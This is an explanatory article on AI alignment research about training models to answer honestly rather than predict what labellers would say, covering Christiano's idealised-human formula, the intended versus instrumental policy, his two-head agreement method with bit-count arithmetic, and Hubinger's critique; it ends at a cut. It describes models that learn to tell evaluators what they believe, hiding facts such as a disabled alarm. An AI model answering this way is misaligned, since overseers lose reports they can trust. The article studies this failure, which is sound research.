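# Training AI to answer as an idealised human would, rather than as people actually do

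## Three answers a model could learn to give

Developers teach many AI systems to answer questions by showing them people's answers. A labeller, a person whose answers or judgements serve as training data, watches a video or reads a document and answers a question about it. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, a measure of how far the model's answers are from the labeller's. After enough examples, the model answers new questions roughly as the labeller would.

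So wherever the labeller would have been wrong, a well-trained model tends to be wrong too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) anticipates this kind of problem in any scheme that learns human values by asking people questions, because people have limited knowledge, reason imperfectly and are biased in various ways. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend), raised the possibility that training could instead recover the better answer the labeller would give after reasoning perfectly from the same evidence.

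The actual human answer is what a real labeller says, subject to errors and limited time, memory and attention. The idealised human answer is what a human would say after perfect inference from their own prior beliefs and the available observations. The intended answer is what the AI's own knowledge implies, expressed in human concepts. All three are usually the same on easy questions. For example, if a clear video shows a cat on a sofa, all three answers are that there is a cat on the sofa. A training set of easy questions may therefore not show which of the three the model has learned to give.

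### What perfect reasoning means

A perfect reasoner is defined here as one who uses Bayesian updating. The reasoner starts with a prior, which is the probability they give to each possibility before making an observation. They then rule out every possibility that conflicts with what they observe, and scale up the probabilities of the remaining ones until they add to 100%. The result is the posterior, which they use to answer questions.

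Christiano wrote this down as a formula:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The letter s stands for a trajectory, a complete story of how events in some part of the world might go, including which objects there are, where they start and how they move. P is the human's prior over such stories. It covers how things usually begin (cars are on roads, fish are in the sea) and how they usually develop (objects mostly obey Newton's laws). The function O gives what the human would observe if a given story were true. The Greek letter ω is the actual observation, such as a particular piece of video. So P(s | O(s) = ω) is the posterior, which is the prior restricted to the stories that would have produced exactly this observation.

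The last two terms are q, the question in ordinary language, and Answer, the function that turns a question and a set of weighted stories into a reply. If most of the remaining weight is on stories in which a cat was in the room and then wandered off, the reply to "Is there a cat in the room?" is something like "there was one, but it has probably gone".

The human's world-model consists of the range of possible stories, the prior, the range of possible observations and the function O. Perfect reasoning does not improve this world-model. The idealised human never makes a slip in arithmetic or forgets a relevant fact, but has the same starting beliefs as the real human and can only consider the same stories. Christiano wanted a simple case that would show a difficulty he expected to remain in more realistic ones. He did not believe that people actually think this way.

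To give the intended answer, the AI reasons with its own world-model, translates the result into human concepts and bases its reply on the translation. It does not use the human's prior at any step.

### Two nights with a burglar alarm

An invented example, not Christiano's, illustrates the three answers with numbers. A warehouse has break-ins on 1% of nights. Its alarm rings on 95% of nights with a break-in and 5% of nights without one. Each morning, someone asks how likely it is that there was a break-in the night before.

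In Christiano's formula, each story determines what the human would observe, so the alarm's unreliability has to be part of the stories themselves. There are four kinds of story, with prior probabilities of 0.95% for a break-in with the alarm ringing, 0.05% for a break-in with the alarm silent, 4.95% for no break-in with the alarm ringing, and 94.05% for no break-in with the alarm silent.

On night one the alarm rings. The probability of a break-in that sets off the alarm is 0.95%, and the probability of a false alarm is 4.95%, so the chance that this alarm is real is 0.95 / 5.90, or about 16%. Put as counts, the alarm rings on 590 of 10,000 nights, and 95 of those alarms are real. A labeller who ignores the base rate (how rare break-ins are) looks only at the alarm's 95% accuracy and answers 95%. The AI knows that a storm set the alarm off.

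On night two the alarm is silent. Two stories remain, a break-in that the alarm missed (prior probability 0.05%) and no break-in with no false alarm (94.05%), so the probability of a break-in is about 0.05%. The labeller reasons that the alarm misses one break-in in twenty and says 5%. The AI knows that a thief disabled the alarm, using a method that the human's world-model doesn't include.

| | Labeller | Idealised human | Intended answer |
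|---|---|---|---|
| Night one: alarm rings, a storm set it off | 95% | about 16% | close to 0% |
| Night two: alarm silent, a thief disabled it | 5% | about 0.05% | close to 100% |

Suppose the owner of the warehouse wants a plain yes or no. On night one, when the alarm rings, the labeller wrongly says yes and the idealised human correctly says no. On night two, when the alarm stays silent, both say no while the thief is driving away. Better reasoning corrects only the first error. If they answer in percentages, better reasoning makes the answer on night two worse, because the idealised human's figure is roughly a hundred times smaller than the labeller's and the true answer is 100%.

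The two failures to reach the intended answer differ in kind. An answer of 16% is fair for someone who has heard the alarm but knows nothing about the weather, because about 16% of such mornings do follow a break-in. The human also understands storms, so a weather report would lower the figure. But the human's world-model does not contain the thief's method, so no amount of careful thought about a silent alarm would lead them to it.

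*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the AI might know more than the human. It may have information that the human lacks, or it may get more out of the same information. In the paper's example of the second, a drone streams its laser-ranging data to a human operator. The operator receives every point but can't make sense of them, while the AI has a good idea of the shapes and distances of the objects around the drone.

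Even trained people make both of the labeller's mistakes. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports how 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in American primary care answered almost the same problem. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it catches every case but also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. The practitioners' median estimate of the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease was 95%, but the correct answer is 2%. For a negative result, their median estimate was 5%, but the correct answer is 0% because the test never misses a case.

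Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, review an early version of the problem in which 18% of a group of physicians gave the correct answer of 2% and 45% said 95%. They caution against treating neglect of the base rate as the general explanation, because the typical errors change with the format of the question. Some people make the opposite mistake and answer with the base rate alone, which at the warehouse would mean saying 1% on both mornings. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) also reports neglect of base rates "in varying degrees". The labeller in the example therefore shows one of several ways a real labeller might answer.

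The survey by Morgan and colleagues also shows an error that perfect inference would not correct. For a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors, the practitioners' median estimate of the chance of breast cancer before any test was 5%, against 0.2% to 0.3% in the medical literature. After a positive mammogram, their median rose to 50%, against 3% to 9% in the literature. Part of this error came from updating, since many practitioners tended to read too much into the positive result. But applying Bayes' rule to the 5% estimate, with the published accuracy of mammograms, gives a posterior between about 41% and 63%, close to their median of 50%. The calculation is rough because it uses medians over hundreds of people, but it suggests that most of the error was already in the prior, which the idealised human answer keeps.

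### The intended policy and the instrumental policy

In this literature, a policy is the rule a model uses to answer questions. Two policies can agree on every question in the training set and still give different answers to other questions. In June 2021, Christiano described the simplest way of training on human answers, which he called naive, and named the two policies he thought it could produce.

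In this strategy, a developer trains an AI to do a job, such as making money for its user, and also to answer questions about the world, such as why Alice just sent the user $1,000 or what Bob is thinking. The developer trains it on questions that humans can answer reliably. The developer wants the AI's answers to include whatever information it uses in its work. If it bought a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger when somebody asks.

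The intended policy is to answer questions honestly, to the best of the model's knowledge. The instrumental policy is to answer by predicting which answer the labelling process would produce or reward. A model with the instrumental policy gives good answers only as long as they produce a low loss. Such a model need not be plotting against anyone. Christiano was often thinking of models that aim only at a low loss, with no further plan to gain influence.

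Both policies give the same answer when the labeller gets the question right. But after night two, the intended policy reports the thief, while the instrumental policy reports that all was quiet, because the labeller would have written that.

The labels determine which of the three answers the instrumental policy gives. If labellers are hurried and work alone, it gives the actual human answer. If the developer gives them more time, better tools and someone to check their arithmetic, the labels move closer to the idealised human answer, and so does the policy's output. Even a model that has learned to predict a flawless human reasoner is not following the intended policy, because it is still predicting a human.

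Optimists argue that the model must already have a good picture of what is happening to do its job, so answering honestly only requires translating that picture into words. If the translation is reasonably simple, "say what you know" is a compact rule that fits every correct label. Predicting the labeller seems more roundabout, since the model has to work out what happened and then what a particular person, blind spots included, would make of it. Training procedures seem to favour simple rules that fit the data, so optimists expect a capable enough model to learn the intended policy of answering honestly. After about seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of those who were optimistic about alignment were counting on something like this. Many alignment researchers, by contrast, were very sceptical of the whole project.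 He differed from them mainly on method, because he wanted to find the simplest case in which honest generalisation fails before calling the problem hard.

The optimists' argument needs correct labels. Scott Alexander's essay *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains that if a long list of right labels contains a single wrong one, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the list, while "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does. At the warehouse, a model that honestly reports a storm on night one is penalised for disagreeing with the label of 95%, while a model that has learned the labeller's neglect of base rates is not. With no wrong labels, both rules fit the data equally well. Simplicity can also favour saying what the questioner thinks if the model's job already involves predicting people, because the model then has the machinery for guessing a labeller's reply but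 still lacks the translation.

Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this contrast. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives the possibility that is most probable under the AI's own model of the world. They compare the honest agent with the "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator believes. Both theorems concern robustly capable agents, meaning agents that do as well as possible by the training objective however conditions shift. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and an agent can learn the pattern in them, every robustly capable agent is the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that does not favour one robustly capable agent over another may produce either an honest agent or an evaluation simulator.

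The evaluator in these proofs is close to an idealised human. It sees only part of the situation, but it uses the correct probabilities to make the best possible guess from what it sees. The paper calls this assumption overly optimistic. The evaluator's mistakes come from what it cannot observe, not from bad reasoning, so the results apply to training on idealised answers as well as sloppy ones. A night on which the evaluator cannot see that the alarm is dead, and guesses accordingly, is enough for training to reward the wrong answer. The results do not cover the full version of night two, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the evaluator describe the world with the same variables.

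The two results challenge the optimists to different degrees. The result about error-free labels assumes that training favours no capable agent over another, whereas the optimists are betting that real training favours honesty. The theorem shows that someone has to explain why it would. The result about learnable mistakes is harder to answer, because the honest agent scores worse under faulty labels, and a preference for simple rules would have to outweigh the difference. Its weakness is that it assumes perfect capability, which no real model has, and a real model might never learn a rare or subtle pattern of error.

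### Where the idea came from

The worry about instrumental answering predates the formula. In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) imagined a model that is very good at predicting what a woman called Alice will say next. Anyone can check those predictions against what Alice says. To make them, the model may have built a detailed representation of what she is thinking, which nobody can check directly or simply read off. If the model is then trained to talk about Alice's thoughts, with rewards for replies that seem plausible and consistent, it may learn to work out which reply will most please its trainer instead of answering the question. Christiano introduced the term "instrumental policy" in that piece.

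At the end of May 2021, Christiano published a first attempt at a remedy, a training method with two answer heads that must agree. In June he published the post on the naive strategy and, a few days later, one on what happens when the AI and the human have different world-models. HumanAnswer appears in the later post, where he defined the idealised human and granted that real humans make errors and have cognitive limits. He wrote that one could hope to use techniques like those in his May post to learn something like HumanAnswer rather than the human's approximation to it.

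That remark is the whole of the original proposal. He offered it in passing, as a hope, in a post that goes on to argue that even the idealised answer is not good enough, because anything that corrupts the observations also corrupts the answer. By the end of the year, he and two colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, had set out the larger problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which superseded the June post. The report starts from an AI that could tamper with the cameras people use to judge its work. The hope for the idealised answer still rests on the method from May.

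## Christiano's method: two answer heads that must agree

The model in Christiano's May post is given video of the last few days and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. To train it, a developer cuts a recording at some moment, shows the model the part before the cut, and uses people's answers about what happened afterwards as the labels. Suppose the model can predict that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow. The intended policy reports this when asked, but the instrumental policy does not if the blackmailer would have fooled the labellers.

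Christiano said training might produce the instrumental policy because it may be simpler to specify and because it fits the labels better wherever the labellers make mistakes. The first two of his method's three steps address simplicity and assume for now that every label is correct. Step 3 is meant to make the labels good enough for that assumption to be approximately true. He called the method very much a work in progress and thought its specifics were relatively unlikely to hold up.

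### The price of honesty in bits

Both policies use the same world-model. A good world-model already represents people, including those who write the labels, and a fair amount of the process that produces the training set. The instrumental policy then needs only a pointer to the part of the world-model that represents what ends up in the training set. The intended policy needs rules for translating the world-model into natural language. A naive version of those rules encodes the meaning of every word, and much of that information can't be compressed.

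Christiano counted the difference in bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice in specifying a model. The simplicity prior is the assumption that training favours models that take fewer bits to specify. Before any labels come in, it gives a model of k bits a probability of about 2^−k, so each extra bit halves the probability. For the sake of argument, he put the size of the world-model, N, at a trillion bits. A head is the last part of a network, which turns the shared internal computation into one kind of output. He put the intended head at 10,000 bits and the instrumental head at 1,000.

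So the intended model takes N + 10,000 bits to specify, and the instrumental model takes N + 1,000. The 9,000-bit gap, though small next to a trillion, makes the intended model 2^9,000 times less likely at the outset, and labels that both models predict equally well can't change that ratio.

### Step 1: making the honest head pay for itself

The intended model specifies the same information twice. Its world-model includes people who speak English, so it already contains the meanings of English words implicitly, and the intended head then spells them out again. The instrumental model specifies only the people and gets the language from them. This makes it shorter to specify, but it answers as people do. Christiano wanted to avoid the duplication by specifying the language and then inferring much of the model of the people from it.

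Christiano imagined a network with one world-model and two heads. The intended head gives the real answer to a question, and the instrumental head gives the answer a human would give. The developer trains the network on questions that labellers get right, so the two heads should agree on the training set.

Now imagine filling in the network's parameters at random, in two stages:

1. Fill in both heads and part of the world-model, but nothing about how people answer questions.
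2. Fill in the rest of the world-model, people included. If the heads disagree on the training set, throw away this second filling, keep the first, and draw again until they agree.

This is a generative model, a story about how the parameters might have come about. Training then looks for the parameters most likely, under that story, to have produced the labels.

Without the redraws, the two stages together take N + 11,000 bits, which is more than either model with a single head. The first stage takes N/2 + 11,000 bits, for half the world-model and both heads, and the second takes another N/2.

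The redraws lower the price of the second stage. Almost every random filling produces people who use words wrongly, and the intended head, whose rules the first stage has already fixed, contradicts them. If only one filling in 2^10,000 passes the test, each filling that does pass becomes 2^10,000 times likelier than it was, which is a discount of 10,000 bits. The sum is then

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

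which is exactly the price of the instrumental model. In Christiano's phrase, the honest head has "paid for itself" by narrowing down the possible people.

The discount depends on the training set being rich enough to expose people who misuse language and accurate enough for the correct world-model to pass.

The figure of 10,000 comes from comparing two ways of getting correct language by luck. The intended head takes 10,000 bits to specify, so a random draw produces it with probability 2^−10,000. Christiano assumed that a randomly drawn population of humans would use language correctly with the same probability. Amadori, a reader who commented on the post, thought the reduction should be only 9,000 bits, the difference between the lengths of the two heads. That would leave the honest pair at N + 2,000 bits, still more than the instrumental model needs. Christiano replied, correctly given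 his assumption, that the instrumental head's 1,000 bits specify how to look up what a human says, which has no bearing on how likely a random human is to say the right thing.

The assumption is more doubtful. Christiano's own "silly example" against it is a world-model that simulates physics from the big bang until language users evolve and take over. Random draws from such a model might produce competent speakers far more often than one time in 2^10,000, which would shrink the discount. He expected that combining the method with iterated amplification, in which people answer hard questions with the help of AI systems, would deal with such cases, but he did not work this out.

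### Why the two heads don't just become copies of each other

Several readers were puzzled about why the agreement condition wouldn't lead training to produce two instrumental heads. Two heads agree most easily when they are identical, and under a simplicity prior a second copy adds almost no complexity.

The two heads might be copies of each other, but the agreement condition gives such a pair no discount. Copies agree whatever the world-model looks like, so every way of filling it in passes the test. An intended head and an instrumental head agree only if the people in the world-model answer correctly. This is rare, so that pair gets a large discount.

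This works only because the redraws repeat the second stage and leave the first alone. An invented example, not Christiano's, illustrates this. Suppose the first stage produces two instrumental copies with probability 1/8 and a mixed pair with probability 1/64, and the second stage produces the correct world-model with probability 1/1,000. The two copies agree under every world-model, while the mixed pair agrees under one in eight of them, including the correct one.

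Suppose the developer redraws everything after each failure. The copies with the correct world-model start at 1/8,000, and the mixed pair with the correct world-model starts at 1/64,000. Both pass the test, so discarding the failures scales both probabilities up by the same factor, and the copies remain eight times likelier. If the developer instead redraws only the second stage, the copies stay at 1/8,000. For the mixed pair, the correct world-model is one of the few that pass the test, so its probability rises from 1/1,000 to 8/1,000. This brings the mixed pair's total to 1/64 × 8/1,000 = 1/8,000, the same as the copies'.

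In general, the two-stage procedure divides the original probability of a complete set of parameters by the chance that its first stage leads to agreement:

p(first, second) / p(agreement | first)

A first stage that makes agreement hard gets a small denominator and a large boost.

In the example the mixed pair only ties, and Christiano thought the same holds in general. The second stage can always make the heads agree by overwriting one with a copy of the other. Christiano expected training to find a way round this even if the developer locks the intended head, for instance by building a copy of that head inside the world-model. The chance of agreement therefore never falls much below the chance of drawing an intended head from scratch, so the discount can at best offset the low chance of drawing the intended head in the first place. Step 1 removes a bias towards predicting people but cannot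 create a bias towards honesty.

Christiano's procedure makes the two heads agree by solving a very hard search problem once, during training. An ordinary simplicity prior ought to find any short description by itself, and a single program could in principle store only the first stage and the instruction "now make the heads agree". But that program would have to solve the search problem again every time somebody asked it a question.

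### The training objective

Real training does not redraw parameters at random. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, starts from an initial setting θ₀ and changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. Christiano treated this as fitting the data while paying a penalty for the squared distance from the starting point, known as an L2 penalty. In his version θ₁ is the setting after the first stage and θ₂ the final one. L(θ₂) is the log probability that the first head gives to the labels, and C(θ₂) is the average difference between the two heads on the training set. Training then maximises

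L(θ₂) − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² − ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² − λC(θ₂) − log ∫ exp(−‖θ₂′ − θ₁‖² − λC(θ₂′)) dθ₂′

Term by term:

- L(θ₂) rewards the first head for fitting the labels.
- ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖² is the price of the first stage, measured from the starting point.
- ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² is the price of the second stage, measured from where the first ended.
- λC(θ₂) is the penalty for disagreement. The number λ is large, and it is finite only so that gradient descent has a smooth surface to work on.
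- The integral adds up all the ways θ₂′ in which the second stage might have gone, counting those near θ₁ with agreeing heads the most. If there are few of them, the integral is small, its logarithm is very negative, and subtracting it raises the score. This is the discount from the bit count.

One reader objected that the formula adds up quantities of different kinds, since a distance between parameters is not a log probability. The distance can be treated as a log probability if the prior over parameters is a bell curve centred on the starting point, because the logarithm of a bell curve falls with the squared distance from its centre. The width of the curve determines how much weight the distance gets relative to the other terms.

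The score isn't highest when θ₁ and θ₂ are equal, as another reader suspected, which would have made the first stage pointless. Suppose a single parameter has to move two units from its starting value. If the first stage does all the moving, the penalty is 2² + 0² = 4. If each stage moves it one unit, the penalty is 1² + 1² = 2. The integral also rewards a first stage that makes the heads disagree, so that a better world-model brings them back into agreement.

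Christiano conceded a weakness that the same arithmetic shows. Under the bit count, the developer can put any piece of the model in either stage without using extra bits. The L2 penalty instead pulls every parameter towards the halfway point, so it spreads each piece over both stages. An L1 penalty, which measures plain distance, would fit the argument better, since moving a parameter two units adds two to the penalty however the stages divide the distance. Christiano did not particularly believe this exact formula would work and was more interested in the general approach.

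The integral also takes a lot of computation, because following it literally requires a complete search over second stages each time θ₁ changes. Christiano was fairly optimistic about avoiding this. The best second stage should change only slowly as θ₁ changes, so training can alternate small steps on the two. Developers already use a similar approach for generative adversarial networks, alternating between training one network to produce fake images and training another to detect them.

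Christiano was less comfortable about another shortcut: gradient descent could make the heads agree by making the modelled world so simple that every question has an easy answer. To block this, he proposed holding the intended head fixed when computing how to reduce disagreement. This makes the method more likely to work in a real network, but he knew of no counterpart to it in the random-draws account on which the bit count relies. He wrote that he felt very uneasy about the situation.

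### Step 2: two grades of labels

After step 1 the honest pair is no longer at a disadvantage, but it has no advantage either, and many other functions also fit the training set. The training process needs a way to select the one the developer wanted. A common idea is to add examples of, for instance, blackmail and label them with extra care. But the model can learn to predict the careful labelling process instead of the careless one, and the developer can't supply examples where the careful process goes wrong, because nobody would notice the mistakes.

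Christiano's second step uses the gap between careless and careful labels. In the simple labelling process, a person on the spot answers the question. In the complex process, the developer collects camera footage, answers from many people and traces from computer programs, then tries their best to work out the right answer, possibly with help from AI systems. The complex process can also label hypothetical cases invented by a generative model. At the warehouse with the burglar alarm, the simple label comes from whoever unlocks the door in the morning, and the complex label comes from someone who checks the storm records and knows about base rates.

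The method uses two datasets. The small one holds only questions that the simple process answers correctly. The large one contains all of those plus perhaps 10% more, where the complex process reveals a mistake in the simple one's answer. Both heads have to agree on the small dataset, but only the first head has to fit the large one.

The large dataset rules out a first head that predicts the simple process, but not one that predicts the complex process, since that head fits every label. Suppose the developer skipped step 1, trained one-headed models on the small dataset and discarded those that failed on the large one. With Christiano's figures of 2,000 bits for predicting the complex process and 10,000 for honesty, almost all the remaining models would predict the complex process. The bits saved through step 1 have to make up the difference.

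He therefore considered every pairing of three possible heads. A simple head predicts the simple process (1,000 bits), a complex head predicts the complex process (2,000 bits), and an intended head answers honestly (10,000 bits).

| First head, second head | Bits for both heads | Discount | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intended, simple | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 | the pair Christiano hoped for |
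| intended, complex | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 | acceptable |
| intended, intended | 10,000 | none | N + 10,000 | acceptable |
| complex, simple | at least 2,000 | at most 1,000, by assumption | N + 1,000 or more | bad |
| complex, complex | 2,000 | none | N + 2,000 | bad |
| complex, intended | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 | bad |
| simple, with any of the three | – | – | – | does not fit the large dataset |

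The hoped-for pair comes out cheapest, 1,000 bits ahead of most of its rivals. This needs what Christiano called a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions":

- All three heads agree on the small dataset, and the intended and complex heads also agree on the large one.
- The complex head costs more than the simple head. Christiano's main ground for this was that the complex process can use AI assistants as large as the model in training. A model can't easily simulate something its own size, so it would need a more roundabout way to predict the result. His biggest concern was that the simple head might need equally elaborate tricks to run efficiently.
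- The small dataset is rich enough to earn back all 10,000 bits of the intended head.
- Agreement between the simple and complex heads on the small dataset is unsurprising, with a probability of at least 2^−1,000 under a random world-model. The reasoning is that in ordinary cases the two processes give the same answer, and that knowing what counts as an error takes little information compared with knowing a language. Christiano called this one possibly "dicey".
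- The complex head is harder to specify than the simple head even for a model that already has the intended head. The total for the pair "complex, intended" depends on this.

The most worrying row is "complex, simple". If the two processes agree less automatically than Christiano supposed, the discount for that pair grows, and a model that predicts careful labellers becomes as easy to specify as an honest one, or easier. He also allowed that something outside these pairings might beat them all. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the proposal with him, looked for such cases in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*.

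None of the three heads computes HumanAnswer, the candidate Christiano hoped for in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Whether training would select such a head depends on what the complex process corrects. Suppose that, on the night a storm sets off the alarm, the complex process corrects only the arithmetic. The label moves from 95% to the idealised human's 16%, while the honest answer is close to 0%. If the complex process also looks up the weather, the label drops to nearly 0% and the honest head matches it. So careful reasoning in the complex process moves the first head towards the idealised answer, and extra evidence moves it further, towards the answer implied by the model's own information. It is unknown how many bits a head for HumanAnswer would need.

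### Step 3: labels without the errors that matter

The argument so far assumes that the intended policy agrees with every label. If it doesn't, enough data can outweigh its advantage in the prior, because that advantage is a fixed number of bits, while the penalty for disagreeing with labels grows with the dataset.

In another invented example (not Christiano's), suppose 1% of labels are wrong in a way that the instrumental model can predict. Suppose also that each wrong label reduces the honest model's advantage by 5 bits, meaning that the honest model gave that label 1/32 of the probability the instrumental model gave it. If the honest model starts with the 1,000-bit advantage from step 2, that advantage is gone after 20,000 labels, because 200 of them are wrong and 200 × 5 = 1,000 bits. With half the error rate, it is gone after 40,000 labels. To keep any of the advantage through a billion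 labels, the developer would need an error rate below one in five million.

The calculation holds only if the errors are predictable. If labellers make mistakes at random, the instrumental model can't predict them any better than the honest one, so neither has an advantage. The dangerous errors are systematic ones, which labellers share or repeat.

Flawless labels seemed impossible to Christiano, so he aimed for labels that "aren't wrong in any way that the model can identify". Suppose one person glances round a room to count the chairs and misses one hidden behind something else, and a second person studies the video and misses it too. The simple and the complex process then give the same wrong number. If the model doesn't know the chair exists, or could never have reported it correctly, the wrong label doesn't push it away from honest answering. The label does push it towards predicting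 what people would say when the model knows about the chair and also understands why people overlook it.

His main proposal was to train the model on comparisons instead of having it reproduce human answers. The model produces two answers, and the developer adds the pair to the dataset only if one is clearly better. An honest answer then loses only when the labellers confidently prefer something worse. In the discussion of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a commenter argued that wording poses a further problem for honest answering, because most questions have many correct answers in different words, and matching a labeller's wording requires a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks. Christiano replied with the same proposal, under which training penalises only answers that are unambiguously worse, and added that it still had a lot of problems. He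 also suggested this approach for the small dataset of step 2. When a reader assumed that labels from the two processes need only be equivalent in meaning, he answered that they probably have to be exactly equal, or the instrumental policy will do better than the intended one, and that judging only obvious comparisons is the most likely way to achieve this.

The model can help with the remaining errors. An error is dangerous only if the model understands how it came about. If the model can answer a wide enough range of questions, the labellers could ask it to explain the error. They would only need to find its explanation ("there is a chair behind the curtain, and the camera can't see it") plausible enough to withdraw their confident judgement, even if they couldn't confirm it.

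The model might invent elaborate excuses. Christiano granted that this procedure doesn't penalise plausible excuses, but it doesn't reward them either, so the prior still favours honesty if steps 1 and 2 have worked. Step 3 therefore depends on the earlier steps, which also depend on it.

As a simple precaution, he also suggested collecting no training data in situations where strong adversaries are trying to mislead the labellers. The model needs clean past training data to work today, but doesn't need today's data to be clean. He also mentioned ways to make labellers more reliable and harder to manipulate, which he described as "more like hopes than algorithms".

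### How much error is too much

Christiano and colleagues return to the subject in an appendix to their report on eliciting latent knowledge. The two candidates there are the direct translator, which maps the AI's knowledge into human concepts, and the human simulator, which works out what a human would believe from the observations. They write that learning the direct translator in some sense requires "zero systematic error".

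They nevertheless treat data quality as secondary. Training might find the human simulator even with perfect data, so the procedure has to change anyway, and until it does, nobody knows what sort of data it needs. A procedure that favours the direct translator on perfect data would also tolerate a small amount of error, though how small is hard to say in advance. They acknowledge that others disagree and cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected the problem to persist for sufficiently powerful AI because the best way to predict a person's labels always involves modelling that person.

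The appendix turns the idea of clear-cut comparisons into a scoring rule. Each answer is compared with a generated alternative and gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse, and 0 otherwise. This rule works poorly for probabilities. Even if a diamond turns out to still be in its vault, an answer that gave this a 10% chance is not unambiguously worse than one that gave it 90%. The appendix therefore proposes asking the model about one definite course of events at a time, sampled from its predictions, and estimating probabilities from many samples.

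A second AI could also point out how the labellers might be wrong. It does no harm if this often leaves them unsure, as long as enough cases remain in which they are confident and right, with an error rate of perhaps one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues don't find that level of confidence extraordinary when someone is drawing attention to possible mistakes. They also think pointing out these mistakes is relatively easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and the human judgement. Even if they are right, the second AI would also have to be trained, and its training might not reward it for raising the caveats that matter.

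Faster learning would help, because fewer labels mean fewer chances for error. A model that needs 10,000 examples to learn to answer honestly can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. But the speed must not come from letting the question-answering part freely reuse the rest of the network, because the rest already contains a model of people.

Finally, the developer can reserve extra scrutiny for the examples that most affect whether the model is honest. If a handful of examples tips the model from honesty into simulating humans, those examples ought to be unusually influential, and the developer can discard them or relabel them more carefully. To measure each example's influence, the developer needs questions outside the training set on which an honest model and one that simulates humans would disagree. Such questions should be easy to construct for ordinary mistakes, but they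 are hard to construct for a method of theft that nobody has thought of.

### What the method turned into

By the end of 2021 Christiano and colleagues had stopped framing the problem as one of reuse. The May method assumes that the simplest way to predict a labeller is to reuse the world-model's model of them, and it removes the advantage of doing so. But the part of the network that answers questions could build its own model of a human from scratch, which blocking access to the people in the world-model wouldn't prevent. Even this might take fewer bits than honest translation. The researchers considered this the harder and more general case, and called the change of focus a small step forward.

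The idea of offsetting the complexity of honest answering by the information it supplies survived in two forms. One penalises a question-answering component that would be consistent with many different world-models. Honest answers should fit only a world-model that gets a great deal right, so they would be penalised less. Christiano and colleagues dismissed this version because the whole world-model may be much simpler than the translation, in which case honesty would save too few bits to offset the translation's complexity.

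The other form applies to the translation itself. Suppose the AI thinks in terms of quarks. Training could specify only that diamond is some rare arrangement of quarks that is hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle, then search for whatever fits everything else people know about diamonds. A few facts might pick out the right concept, and the others would then hold without being specified, which would help confirm the choice. The difficulty is describing the range of candidates briefly while excluding the human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues were not sure that such a description exists.

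## Where the two-head method breaks

Christiano soon doubted that his method avoided the instrumental policy. In June 2021 he wrote, "I don't think I succeeded", in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, though he remained fairly optimistic that some approach could avoid it. In July, Evan Hubinger published the results of a longer search for flaws, carried out with Christiano, in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Hubinger looked only at step 1, which is supposed to remove the handicap on honest answering, and mostly considered models that fit every label perfectly. Even under those generous conditions, he found several ways for step 1 to fail.

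### A model in three parts

Hubinger simplified the question-answering model to three parts that run one after another. A world-model takes an input, such as a video, and produces basic statements about the situation. A deduction step works out what follows from them. The last part takes the question and the deduced statements and produces an answer in words. Two versions of this last part correspond to Christiano's intended and instrumental heads:

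- The honest map, f+, translates the question into the model's internal logical language, finds the answer among the deduced statements and translates it back.
- The mimicking map, f−, looks for a deduced statement of the form "the human would answer a to question q" and outputs a. It can treat the question as a string of characters without representing what it means.

On the night a thief disables the warehouse alarm, a capable model would deduce both that a thief disabled the alarm, which the honest map reports, and that the labeller would put the chance of a break-in at 5%, which the mimicking map reports.

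### Copying the biases along with the language

Before turning to the two-head method, Hubinger asked whether honest answering requires special training. If the honest map could reuse the information about language in the world-model's representation of people, it would need few extra bits, and an ordinary simplicity prior would no longer favour mimicry. He thought this very plausible, but described two kinds of world-model for which it fails.

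The two-head method breaks in two cases. In the first, the world-model represents people neuron by neuron. This model contains the information about language, but no short rule extracts it. In the second, the world-model represents people at a higher level and includes an explicit procedure for how they reason in natural language. To predict people well, that procedure has to include their mistakes. The simplest way for the honest map to reuse the procedure is to copy all of it, including the mistakes. The supposedly honest model then behaves just like the mimicking one.

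Suppose that on the night the alarm rings, the AI this time has no weather report, so the honest answer is also about 16%. If the honest map uses the labeller's procedure for turning facts about alarms into a probability of a break-in, it leaves out the base rate and gives 95%.

The honest map could keep the language and drop the errors only by specifying which parts of the procedure are errors, which takes extra bits. Anyone hoping to recover the idealised human answer faces the same difficulty. A model that only has to predict what people say can represent neglect of base rates as another regularity, without marking it as a mistake.

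The two-head method would avoid this shortcut if it worked as planned. It fills in the honest head before the world-model contains any people, so there is no human reasoning to copy yet. Writing the labellers' errors into that head from scratch would take extra bits, and on questions that labellers answer correctly, those bits would not narrow down the possible people. This potential benefit is why it matters whether the method's bit savings are real.

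### What the defender has to show

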